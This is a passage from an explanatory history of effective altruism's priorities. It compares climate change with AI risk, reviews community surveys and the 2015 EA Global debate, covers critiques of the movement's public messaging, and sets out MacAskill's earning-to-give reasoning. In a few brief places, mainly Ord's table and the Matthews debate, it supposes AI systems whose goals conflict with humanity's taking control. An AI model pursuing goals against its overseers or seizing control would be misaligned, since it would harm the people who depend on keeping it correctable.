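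Halstead's optimistic estimate for the Clean Air Task Force's future projects was 31.4 tonnes per dollar, or about three cents a tonne, less than 1/150 of MacAskill's figure for Cool Earth. Lobbying can look this cheap because a small group may influence how a government spends billions, but nobody can observe what the government would have done without the lobbying. Johannes Ackva, who later led Founders Pledge's climate work, thought the 2018 analysis had "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions", according to *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*.

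### Ord's table

At the movement's 2018 conference, MacAskill asked Toby Ord whether effective altruists neglected climate change too much, and Ord said they probably did. Scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, but they gave that range only a 66% probability, which left about a one-in-six chance of warming above 4.5°C. Ord said he was a lot more worried about climate change than before he began looking into it.

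His book *The Precipice* (2020) nevertheless put climate change far below AI. It gives his best estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
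| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All existential risks, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his estimate were three times too high for AI and three times too low for climate change, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous.

Toby Ord thought there was a roughly even chance that people would build machines this century that outperform them at almost everything. If they did, he thought there was about a one in five chance that humanity would lose control of its future, which put the overall risk from AI at about one in ten. For climate change, he looked for a way that extreme warming could directly destroy humanity's potential and found none that convinced him. He still put the risk at one in 1,000, because scientists might have missed something.

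Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is much less reliable than his estimate for climate change. Scientists have measured the climate for decades and can study its distant past, whereas Ord was forecasting the behaviour of machines that didn't exist. A reader could reasonably lower his AI figure by a lot, but would have to divide it by 100 to make the two risks equal.

### Could warming kill everyone?

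Benjamin Hilton went through the direct routes to extinction in a 2022 profile that 80,000 Hours still publishes in revised form. He first supposed that people burn all recoverable fossil fuel, which is 2,860 gigatonnes of carbon by the highest estimate he found. Carbon dioxide would then reach about 2,000 parts per million, compared with 415 when he wrote, and there would be a one in six chance of more than 9°C of warming by 2100. A disputed study suggested that the clouds shading much of the ocean could break up at around 1,300 parts per million, adding 8°C, which could bring the total to about 13°C.

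At 13°C of warming, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in places that are now temperate. Farming would probably fail in India at anything above 10°C. One expert told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of people would die. But there would still be land cool enough to live on and farm. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by around 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, though most of the world's land would stay dry. Hilton also considered whether the oceans could boil away, as they may have done on Venus, but in most models human emissions can't cause this.

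This is good evidence that some people would survive. It is weaker evidence about whether they could rebuild, which also matters under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Hilton himself raised the concern that if people had burned all the accessible coal and oil, survivors of a later disaster such as a nuclear war would have to rebuild without those fuels.

Climate change is most likely to cause catastrophe directly by disrupting food supplies, and cooling could disrupt them more than warming. A shutdown of the Atlantic current that carries heat north could cool the northern hemisphere by 3 to 5°C, and a single day of frost can destroy a season's crop. Townsend's *Is climate change the world's biggest problem?* summarised a 2022 report in which Halstead and Ackva examined this danger for Giving What We Can. They thought humanity could still feed itself, but that the harm to people could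 be severe. Britain could make up for much of the loss with irrigation, but they were less sure that poorer countries could adapt.

In 2026, Todd made a broader argument from economic growth. With 5°C of warming, wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18% because of a longer growing season, while maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%. Overall crop yields have risen by around 200% since 1961, even as the planet warmed. If they only doubled by 2100 and climate change then cut them by 30%, yields would still be 40% higher than they are now.

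Todd applied the same reasoning to income. With growth of 2.5% a year, people in 75 years would be about six times richer. If climate change reduced that income by 30%, a figure he took from the most pessimistic analyses, they would still be 4.2 times richer.

These averages could hide a great deal of suffering. Todd accepted that lower maize yields might cause famine near the equator, and a country can suffer famine after two bad harvests even if yields rise over the century. The 30% figure is also not the worst estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, one reanalysis of a leading economic model found a 95% range from an 84% loss of income to a 359% gain. An 84% loss would leave people slightly poorer than today, even after sixfold growth, though a range that wide mostly shows that the method has little predictive power.

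### Climate change as a risk factor

In April 2019, Louis Dixon argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement underrated climate change. He had moved from climate change to animal welfare and then to existential risk, and was frustrated by how little the 80,000 Hours podcast offered on a subject he still cared about. When he emailed 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin suggested that he write a post.

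Dixon agreed that climate change was probably not an existential risk in itself. He called it a risk factor, a term Ord had used for great-power war. He argued that governments struggling with more than 4°C of warming would find it harder to agree on disarmament or on rules for dangerous technologies, and that people driven from their homes might join a group willing to use biological weapons.

He also thought that the criteria of scale, neglectedness and solvability ignored urgency. Doctors can still treat a tropical disease in 50 years, perhaps more easily than now, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after people release it. He worried that the movement put people off by seeming not to care about climate change, the problem that had brought many of them to it.

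Dixon overstated the danger when he took Ord to mean that warming had a 17% chance of passing 4.5°C even if the world kept to a 2°C path. That figure applied to a doubling of carbon dioxide. A 2020 review has since narrowed the estimated warming from a doubling to a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C, so the chance of more than 4.7°C is now closer to one in 20.

Catherine Richards and colleagues at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk drew a diagram of the links that published studies had found between warming, food shortages and the collapse of societies. In such a diagram, a failed harvest raises prices, which can drive people to migrate or fight, and fighting makes the next harvest smaller. The researchers worried more about sudden shocks to food supplies than about average yields. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster, had told the 80,000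 Hours podcast about a British government study of harvests failing on several continents at once. The study estimated the chance at about 1% a year, and at around 80% over the century as the climate changed.

The best-known version of this case is "Climate Endgame", which Luke Kemp of the same centre and ten co-authors published in 2022. They did not estimate the chance of extinction, arguing that nobody could because researchers had concentrated on the Paris targets of 1.5 and 2°C. They said IPCC reports gave warming of 3°C or more far less attention than its probability deserved. They wanted research on famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and on how one failure might set off another. They were also concerned because past changes in the climate had contributed to mass extinctions and to the fall of earlier societies.

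This is a strong argument for research but a weaker one for ranking climate change higher, because the unknown effects of 4°C of warming could prove better than expected as well as worse. AI is also harder to model than the climate, so anyone who raises their estimate of climate risk because of uncertainty should do the same for AI. The disagreement was not simply between two camps, since Goodwin Gibbins, one of Kemp's co-authors, also gave 80,000 Hours comments on its climate profile.

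### Halstead's replies

Halstead's own book-length report, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), breaks the problem into how much people emit, how much warming follows, and how much damage the warming does. He expected cleaner technology and stronger policy to keep the world from reaching the highest emissions that scientists had considered. He called climate change one of the world's most important problems, but thought engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war were more pressing because they were so neglected.

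Halstead defended this view in a long forum discussion of Hilton's profile. Haydn Belfield, of the Cambridge centre, placed climate change in roughly the same tier as nuclear and biological risks, though he did not include AI. Halstead replied that a danger with larger direct effects will usually have larger indirect effects too. If anyone could make biological weapons, for instance, countries might have to shut down trade and travel repeatedly and keep everyone under surveillance. By comparison, fighting within poor farming countries, where most climate researchers expected trouble, looked much less dangerous for humanity as a whole.

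Halstead cited a review in which food consumption per person rose by 2050 in every scenario, even with 2.5°C of warming by then. He added that the world already lives through large shocks. He said food prices had risen by about 200% between 2004 and 2011, far more than any climate effect he had seen researchers predict. Civilisation survived those price rises, but they were not harmless. Riots broke out in many countries when food prices rose in 2008, and some researchers think high prices helped set off the Arab uprisings in 2011.

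Halstead's answer on war was more persuasive. The great-power wars that members feared most involved the United States and China or Russia. The usual explanations for how such wars might start were one power overtaking another, promises to defend places such as Taiwan, and false alarms about a nuclear attack. None of these depends much on temperature. Belfield suggested that a heatwave might cause a crisis between India and Pakistan that led to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Halstead accepted that climate change could add to such tensions, but said that badly priced water or Indian nationalism could too. He knew of no evidence that climate change had ever caused a war between countries.

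Ackva took a position between the two. He agreed that much of the research on climate impacts was too alarmist, but thought Halstead was too confident about indirect effects. For example, anger at the countries that caused the warming or political upheaval in South Asia might affect the risk of bioterrorism.

### How to count indirect effects

Hilton had tried to estimate these effects. In 2022 he supposed that climate change had about a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction directly, and guessed that its contribution through other risks was at most ten times larger, or one in 1,000. The current profile puts the direct risk at one in a million and the indirect risk at about one in 10,000. The direct estimate fell by a factor of 100, while the indirect estimate went from at most ten times the direct one to about 100 times.

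Ackva had objected to this step. He argued that nothing in the evidence links the indirect risk to the direct one, so the indirect risk could be large even if the direct risk was tiny.

If climate change increased Ord's total estimate of existential risk, one in six, by just 1%, it would add about one in 600, which is more than his estimate for either climate change or nuclear war. That is easy to believe, so Dixon and the Cambridge researchers had good reason to criticize rankings based on direct effects. To match AI's one in ten, however, climate change would have to be responsible for about 60% of the total risk in Ord's table, which is much harder to believe.

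Even if climate change indirectly added a lot to existential risk, that wouldn't settle whether people should work on it. Someone worried about nuclear war can try to prevent accidental launches instead of cutting emissions. 80,000 Hours thinks it usually makes sense to tackle a threat directly, particularly when the indirect approach is already well funded. Ackva didn't think people could take that for granted, because whether AI turns out safely might depend mostly on relations between the great powers in 2035, and hardly at all on research into AI safety.

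The effective altruism movement has spent little on research into how far climate change threatens human survival. Open Philanthropy did fund one study of how climate change might affect the risk of great-power or nuclear war, with a $5,250 grant recorded in its *Ann Garth climate change research*.

### How much weight future people get

People who accept Bostrom's argument think extinction matters far more than any disaster humanity recovers from, so the priority they give climate change depends almost entirely on the dispute over tiny probabilities of extinction. That dispute hardly matters to people who care mostly about the living and their children, because they would look first at how many people warming is likely to kill.

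One study estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warmed by 2.4°C. It counted only deaths from changes in temperature, leaving out floods, crop failures and unrest. Spread over 80 years, 83 million is about a million deaths a year, close to the annual toll from tuberculosis or diarrhoea. That makes climate change a major global health problem, but donors then have to compare it with others, many of which are cheap to treat.

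Rethink Priorities' *Climate change versus GHD interventions* compared climate philanthropy with global health programmes. In its model, saving a life through climate philanthropy cost about $10,000, counting only deaths from heat and fossil-fuel air pollution. The best global health programmes could save an adult for about $1,600 or a young child for about $2,550, so they saved roughly four to six times as many lives per dollar. Climate giving became competitive only when the researchers added less certain effects, such as tipping points and lasting damage to economic growth.

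Climate change therefore tends to come second whichever view of the future a donor takes, behind malaria on one view and AI on the other. It does better with donors who are unsure which view to take, and Townsend recommended it to them as good from several points of view. It may also appeal to someone who cares about future people but doubts that anyone can reduce the risk of extinction. A one-metre rise in sea level this century would lead to a rise of about ten metres over the next 10,000 years, and few other things people do now will have effects that predictably last so long.

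### Whether a crowded field can use more people

Nobody in this dispute denied that work on climate change attracts an enormous amount of money, but they disagreed about what that implies for the next person to join. 80,000 Hours expected newcomers to find fewer easy gains left.

Climate funding is very unevenly distributed. Cars emit about four times as much carbon dioxide as cement production, yet electric cars get far more than four times the attention. Since governments and companies spend 100 to 200 times as much on the climate as philanthropists do, a small donor can have a large effect by changing where that government and company money goes. Townsend called this the main reason to expect climate philanthropy to be cost-effective.

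Dixon made the more practical point that 80,000 Hours had about three million readers, while the movement's own organisations had few jobs to offer them. Many of those readers would never work on AI safety but could design batteries or cut emissions at an energy company, so a ranking meant for the next suitable person was of little use to them.

On Ackva's account, the case for steering donations is better than the case for steering careers. He told 80,000 Hours that the next 10 to 15 years might largely settle the world's climate policies and technologies. People usually do their best work after a decade or more in a field, so someone starting now could be too late. Anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years faces the same problem when starting a career in AI.

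Halstead and Ackva had both spent years working on climate change and had professional reasons to rank it highly. Yet in 2022 they thought that donors who cared about the long term and had no attachment to a particular cause could do more good through biosecurity and AI.

### The lower category and the donors who stayed

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change from its top group of problems to near the top of its "other pressing problems", alongside global health. The organisation noted that climate finance had nearly doubled since the estimate in its 2022 profile, to $1.265 trillion a year, although the IPCC still called for three to six times as much.

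The outlook for warming had also improved. In 2014, forecasts put warming by 2100 at about 3.9°C under existing policies. Ten years later, they put it at about 2.7°C, or 2.1°C if governments kept their promises. Batteries had become 97% cheaper in 30 years, and electric cars had gone from 4% of new car sales in 2020 to 18% in 2023. These changes made extreme outcomes less likely, though 80,000 Hours still saw a "non-negligible" chance of 4°C.

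The organisation kept climate jobs on its job board and told people already working on climate change that they did not need to change careers. It also said that its rankings left out one common reason for caring about the problem, which is that climate change unjustly does the most harm to the countries that did least to cause it. A reader who gives that reason much weight could accept all the organisation's figures and still choose climate work.

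Donors can follow the movement's climate advice without accepting its ranking. Founders Pledge tries to reduce expected damage across many possible futures, including the worst ones, while a newer group, Giving Green, looks for the ways of cutting emissions that will prevent the most human suffering. Rethink Priorities' *Climate research in effective altruism* estimated in late 2023 that the two had probably influenced $50 million to $100 million in donations. Even $100 million is less than 2% of what philanthropists worldwide now give to climate work in a year.

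Some members want the movement to do more about climate change. *New Research*, a recent forum post, argues that effective altruists overlook it, and points out that many donors think only a few decades ahead and choose between climate funds and global health. Even very optimistic figures have not been enough for donors who put extinction first. The forum analysis of Founders Pledge's climate fund estimated that it prevents about 2,000 tonnes of emissions per dollar, which is hard to believe, since at that rate $20 million would cancel a whole year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The fund still fell short of most of the standards the analysis collected from people who fund work on existential risk.

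## How far the members followed: the 2015 conference and the community surveys

Karnofsky, Ord and the staff of 80,000 Hours all put AI risk above climate change, but thousands of other people followed the movement, and many had joined it to fight malaria and extreme poverty. A public argument over whether they shared their leaders' priorities began in August 2015, after a conference at Google's offices in California.

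### A weekend at Google

The Centre for Effective Altruism held three conferences in 2015 under the name EA Global. More than 400 people came to the largest, in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August, according to an attendee's account in HuffPost, *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*. The organisers picked them from over 800 applicants, aiming for equal numbers of core members, looser associates and newcomers. Only 60 people had come to the first summit two years earlier.

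The programme included talks on global poverty, animal advocacy and policy. Jacquelline Fuller, who ran Google's philanthropic arm, described helping GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash in East Africa, by using satellite images to find thatched roofs, which are a sign of poverty. But the main event was a panel on AI safety with Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and two other AI experts. Musk called AI the biggest existential risk he could see "by a fairly significant margin".

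Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member, gave a talk on why effective altruists should put global poverty first. He had expected to sit on a panel. When he learned, about two hours beforehand, that he was giving a talk, he skipped lunch to write it. He said in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that the mix-up was his own fault.

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who had written some of the most sympathetic articles about the movement, was also there. On 10 August he published a report whose title, as reprinted in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), ended "I came away … worried". He thought a movement that began with global poverty was turning into one that paid for computer science research. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), his explanation was that most members were white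 men in the tech industry and had chosen a cause that suited people like themselves.

Several people at the conference told Matthews that poverty was a "rounding error" next to extinction. When he questioned whether anyone could reduce AI risk, the usual answer was that even a minute chance of saving 10⁵² future people was worth more than any work on poverty. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes his reply that this logic could defend "just about anything". He also doubted that anyone could tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰, though the comparison with poverty work depends entirely on which it is.

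### The replies

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered in *Effective altruism is a big tent*, with help from Nick Beckstead and others. They said that members who focused on AI were a minority, and listed four of the movement's organisations that worked mainly on poverty. They also rejected the phrase "rounding error", arguing that fighting poverty helps the long-term future too, because people who escape hunger and disease get more education and produce more. They accepted that the movement was self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse. They put climate change first in their list of existential risks, as the best known and probably the best researched.

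*A response to Matthews on AI risk*, by a forum member named Ryan, defended the cause itself. Ryan pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented Pascal's Mugging as a puzzle, not as a reason to donate. He also argued that future people did not have to count equally. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as the present one and matters a tenth as much, together they outweigh everyone alive by 12 × 0.1, or 1.2 to 1. To defend acting on small odds, he borrowed a comparison from Robert Wiblin. A volunteer on a US presidential campaign has perhaps one chance in 100,000 to one in 10 million of swinging the result, and nobody considers volunteering irrational.

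Matthews had raised four doubts about AI risk, including whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would let a machine take control. Ryan thought that someone who was simply unsure about such claims should give them a probability nearer 50% than zero. Even if the four doubts were independent and each had a 50% chance of being right, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all of them were wrong and the case for AI risk held, which is far more than 10⁻¹⁵. Ryan's argument answers Matthews's doubts about the danger well, but it does much less to show that a donation would reduce that danger, which was also the weak point in Karnofsky's reasoning.

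As one commenter noted, Matthews had written mainly about the movement rather than AI. Some outsiders wanted effective altruists to disown the people who worked on AI. Kaufman, who had just argued for putting poverty first, opposed this in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015).

The organisers had selected the few hundred people who attended the conference, so the attendees' views could not settle what members in general thought. The programme shows what the organisers expected to draw a crowd, and Matthews reported what some attendees told him. Both sides needed a survey to learn about the wider membership.

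### What 813 members said in 2014

Volunteers from two of the movement's groups, .impact and Charity Science, had released a community survey in May 2014. According to *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 2,408 people took it and 1,146 answered enough questions for their responses to be usable. Of these, 813 considered themselves members. They could say they supported as many causes as they liked.

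| Cause | Members who chose it | Share of 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity (charities that support other charities) | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Cause prioritisation | 345 | 42% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Existential risk | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Far future | 233 | 29% |

Many people chose more than one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future, and 441 people, or 54%, chose at least one. An early draft of one article put support for global catastrophic risks at almost 78%, apparently by adding the AI and existential risk rows, which counted many people twice.

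Poverty was therefore the most popular cause, but a majority also supported at least one of the causes that Matthews worried about. At least 207 of the 813 members supported both, since the two groups, of 579 and 441, add up to 1,020. The average member ticked more than four causes, so the survey shows which causes members were willing to support, not which they would put first. Their donations were more traditional. The three charities that the most members gave to were GiveWell's recommendations for 2013, which fought malaria, parasitic worms and poverty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute came fourth.

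The volunteers had no list of effective altruists to sample from, so they advertised the survey wherever they thought members would see it. A commenter called Greg thought this made most of the results uninterpretable. LessWrong, whose readers were much more likely to care about AI, had put the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it out. Greg would not have been surprised if the survey had overcounted LessWrong's readers by 5 to 10%, or by a factor of three.

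Suppose, for illustration, that LessWrong readers were 15% of all members but 45% of respondents, and that 80% of LessWrong readers and 33% of other members chose one of the three long-term causes. The survey would then find 54% support, as the real one did, although true support would be 40%. A larger sample gathered in the same way would have the same bias. The team tried to check for bias by surveying random members of the movement's Facebook group, but about 80% didn't reply.

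As another commenter pointed out, the raw counts are safer to rely on than the percentages. Whatever the true share was, at least 332 self-described members supported work on AI risk in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy, the movement's biggest funder, made it a priority.

### Poverty, AI and climate change in later surveys

Poverty kept its lead for several years. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Cause Selection* combined AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks into one category, which narrowed the gap substantially but still left poverty ahead in 2018. Support for long-term causes had therefore looked weaker than it was partly because the questionnaire divided it among four options.

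AI gained support mainly from people who had already joined. The 2017 survey team observed that newcomers usually started with poverty and found AI more appealing over time. In 2019, 22% of respondents said they had moved to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. That is a large change of opinion, and the total share holding the view was higher because others already held it when they joined. The figure also leaves out people who disliked the new direction and quit. If most of the sceptics leave, the share of members who support AI rises even if nobody changes their mind.

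Support for work on climate change is harder to track because the 2014 survey used the much broader category of environmentalism. Only 15 fewer people chose environmentalism than AI risk that year, even though the movement had far more institutions devoted to AI. By 2019 climate change was a separate option. Respondents that year also had to choose a single broad cause area, and 46% of those whose top cause was climate change picked the long-term future, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*. A total for the long-term future therefore includes many people whose main concern is climate change, so its growth can't be read simply as growing support for work on AI.

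Rethink Priorities' staff agreed with a reader that poverty and climate change were the more mainstream choices among the kind of people the movement attracted, but they had no data on how the general public would rank the causes. If they were right, members were closest to ordinary opinion on the two causes their leaders had moved away from or ranked lower.

The surveys' wording changed too often to measure a precise trend. Someone who gave to malaria charities and also admired AI safety researchers counted towards both causes in 2014, but had to choose one when later surveys asked for a single top priority. That change alone could lower poverty's share by tens of percentage points. When the same surveys let people rate every cause on a scale, interest was more evenly spread. The names given to causes also mattered. A commenter on *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* noted that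 people might assume they knew what "long-term future" meant, although some work on existential risk deals with nearer-term dangers than the campaign to abolish factory farming does.

The introduction to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* mentions Peter Singer's warning that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism could stop the movement from becoming broad-based.

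Matthews had complained about who the members were, and the Centre had promised to do better. Nearly a decade after that promise, the 2024 survey found that the movement was still mostly young, white and male. Members were 68.8% male and 75% white, 70% leaned left, and their average age was 32.4, according to Nolan and Forlini's Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

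### Where the money went

The movement's spending stayed closer to its original purpose than its discussions did. In 2014, members and their allies moved $28 million to GiveWell-recommended charities. By August 2017 the total had reached $260 million, according to Scott Alexander's conference report *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017). Open Philanthropy had moved about $200 million across all its causes.

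Open Philanthropy's AI grants, including its promise to OpenAI, came to about $37.5 million, or about a seventh of GiveWell's $260 million for global health and poverty. The comparison is rough because it counts the promise as money already paid and leaves out smaller donors and later grants. Still, the funding as of 2017 did not reflect the priorities of 80,000 Hours, which by then ranked AI above global health.

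Global health still receives more funding than AI, according to Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. He told AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years, but gave no figures (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

Even exact shares of funding would not show which cause members thought most important. Malaria charities can spend almost any sum on bed nets, while a field with a hundred researchers can't usefully spend $100 million quickly. Someone who thinks AI is the most important cause may also work on it instead of donating, and a table of grants would not include that work.

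### A change of mind or a hidden agenda

In the movement's own histories, people who wanted to do the most good gradually shifted their focus from malaria to extinction because the arguments persuaded them. Many members remember it that way. One wrote in 2013 that he had cared a lot about global poverty, but had come to see through the community the "overwhelming importance" of animals and the far future.

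Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks this history is wrong. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she argued that existential risk was a central aim from the start and that leaders talked about poverty in public to win trust and recruits. She followed the movement's online discussions for four years, collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. She did no interviews, because she expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

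According to Gleiberman, impartiality meant different things to different audiences. Newcomers took it to mean caring about people however far away they live, while committed members took it to cover people however far in the future they live, which leads to Bostrom's conclusion instead of Singer's. Gleiberman connects this to a "funnel", an idea borrowed from marketing, that the Centre described in 2018. A large audience enters at the top through books and newspaper articles, and a few people come out at the bottom as highly committed members, many of them working on AI or other existential risks.

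The early documents support her claim about the Oxford founders. Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. MacAskill wrote favourably about existential risk on internet forums from 2010. In 2022 he told newspaper readers that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". This fits with his forum posts only if he warmed to the idea within about a year of founding Giving What We Can.

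Her most damaging evidence is a 2011 conversation on Felicifia, the utilitarian forum. A student asked why the new careers project talked only about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly right. The leader said the project should talk publicly about saving lives, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk if a good opportunity came up. The leader also guessed that 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were interested in existential risk, while its most committed members were "heavily" interested. At least one organiser, then, knew that the leaders and the members had different priorities and thought it best not to say so publicly.

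Others later said much the same. In 2015 Alexander, who supported AI charities, wrote that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", and Yudkowsky thought that sending money to Africa was the only thing that could be the movement's public face. But the blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples, and told effective altruists to name the cause they really thought best.

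Gleiberman's account fits GiveWell much less well. Karnofsky publicly argued against the leading AI charity in 2012, and he had more influence over the movement's money than anyone in Oxford. The 2015 conference also fits her account poorly. The organisers put Elon Musk on stage to talk about killer machines in front of journalists, in the middle of the period when she says the leaders were selling the movement to the public as a campaign against poverty.

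Some of her other evidence fits both readings. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and were then often convinced by the arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman quotes this as a sign of long-standing intent, but someone who had watched people change their minds could also have written it. The funnel document dates from 2018, when Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours already publicly ranked AI among their top priorities, so it can't show what the founders planned in 2009. She also selected the texts she quotes, so they prove that people held these views but not how many did.

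The concern for poverty was also genuine. Ord was giving away 60% of his salary when MacAskill met him, and Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that members sincerely believe they are doing good. An interest in marketing isn't evidence of deceit, since most new charities develop one eventually. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) quotes MacAskill's remark that his team was just starting to see the importance of good marketing when it chose the movement's name.

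The evidence best supports a mixture of the two accounts. People in Oxford and the rationalists were concerned about existential risk from the start, and some leaders deliberately kept it in the background. GiveWell and a large part of the membership were persuaded later, by arguments that anyone could read. How honest this felt to members depended on how they had found the movement. LessWrong was one of the three most common ways that respondents to the 2014 survey had first heard of it. Its readers had seen Yudkowsky's warnings about AI for years, while readers of MacAskill's newspaper columns had not. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the focus on the far future, but said that the gap between the public message and what leading members thought reminded him, "with some exaggeration", of a conspiracy or a church. Another member took several years to be persuaded and never felt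 deceived.

### The movement under attack in 2026

Matthews had feared that AI was a distraction from real problems, but by 2026 officials in the Trump administration treated effective altruists as a powerful lobby for regulating it. In September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". A White House memo accused it of preferring "shrimp over families", an apparent reference to its work on animal welfare. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that organizations with ties to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

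Nolan and Forlini think the officials want to discredit worries about AI before Congress or the states pass laws based on them. If so, the campaign had not worked by the autumn. They cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This belief had embarrassed some effective altruists in 2015, but it was now held by a majority of Americans, most of whom had no connection to the movement.

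Robinson answered in November that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but that it would be false to say effective altruism "is AI safety". Hutchinson and her colleague wrote something close to this in 2015, but they could describe the members who focused on AI as a minority. Robinson conceded that AI came first in emphasis and pointed to the money instead. He admitted that the movement had gone through several bad years after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, of fraud. Robinson thought the movement was growing again, and cited the turnout at EA Global in New York in October.

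Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the conference, told AFP that he had at first found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thought he had been "totally wrong". Others there stressed that members still interpret the movement's values in different ways.

Members also disagree about how much further to go. Some want to return to global health and animal welfare, now that AI safety has become a movement of its own. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a forum post based on a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, argues instead for taking on more problems that advanced AI may bring, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the concentration of power. That would take the movement well beyond AI safety, but nearly all of the new work would still be about AI.

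## How career advice moved from donating to direct work

In the early years of 80,000 Hours, its staff promoted earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, more than any other idea. By 2015 they recommended it to only a small share of graduates and thought most of the others should work on important problems themselves. They still considered what would happen without the person they were advising, but they now cared about different problems, some of which already had plenty of money.

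### The banker and the charity worker

In *Against common sense*, MacAskill (2011) argued that taking a lucrative job and giving the money away can often make a far greater difference than charity work, which most people think of as the ethical career because of the difference it makes. MacAskill (2014) explained why in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, using the example of a graduate called Sophie.

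Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or she can take a job that pays $150,000, live on $50,000 and donate the other $100,000. Her donations would pay for two charity workers, so she seems to do twice as much good by donating.

MacAskill then considered who would take each job if Sophie turned it down. Suppose she would save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs attract many good applicants, so the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine, and Sophie would add only one life a week. Someone else would fill the lucrative job too, but that person would probably give little away, so nearly all of Sophie's $100,000 is money that charities would not otherwise get. MacAskill made the same point to lawyers in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Which field of law should you go into* (2013), using the example of a passer-by who makes no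 difference by taking over from someone trained in CPR who is already there when a woman has a heart attack.

Money is also easier to redirect than a career. Sophie can donate to the best charity she knows of, while a charity worker can only work where there is a vacancy. If Sophie later decides that climate change matters more than poverty, she can change her donations in an afternoon, but a doctor would find it hard to move into green technology.

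MacAskill multiplied these advantages together. He supposed that a typical graduate could fund two workers, that each would work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the good done in the graduate's own charity job would have happened anyway:

2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

MacAskill called these figures conservative, but they are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If Sophie's offer came from the best charity she knew, the factor of ten would disappear and donating would be only four times as good. If that charity could also find nobody else to do her job, donating would be only twice as good. If it had plenty of money but no suitable applicants, her donation would not help it hire anyone, and she should take the job. He also left out the good that the two extra workers would have done in other jobs.

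### Harmful industries and lost ideals

Many of the best-paid jobs are in industries that harm people. MacAskill's hardest example was an engineer at an oil company who donates her salary. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it, so her choice adds no carbon dioxide. She might even emit less than her replacement, because she cares about the climate. He concluded that people harmed by climate change would want her to take the job, since they might gain from her donations and would lose nothing.

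This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. MacAskill assumed that a charity's first choice would do the job a little better than its second, and an oil company also tries to hire the best applicant. By the same reasoning, a talented engineer would help the company produce more oil than her replacement would. If she deliberately did the job badly, she might lose the salary she meant to donate.

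MacAskill was more careful about financial speculation, which can make wheat prices less stable and so hurt poor people. If someone turned down a trading job, their replacement would make different trades and harm different people. He thought the career could still be justified if the harm was unintended and either smaller than the harm a replacement would cause or far smaller than the good the donations did. He ruled out drug dealing and working as a hit man altogether.

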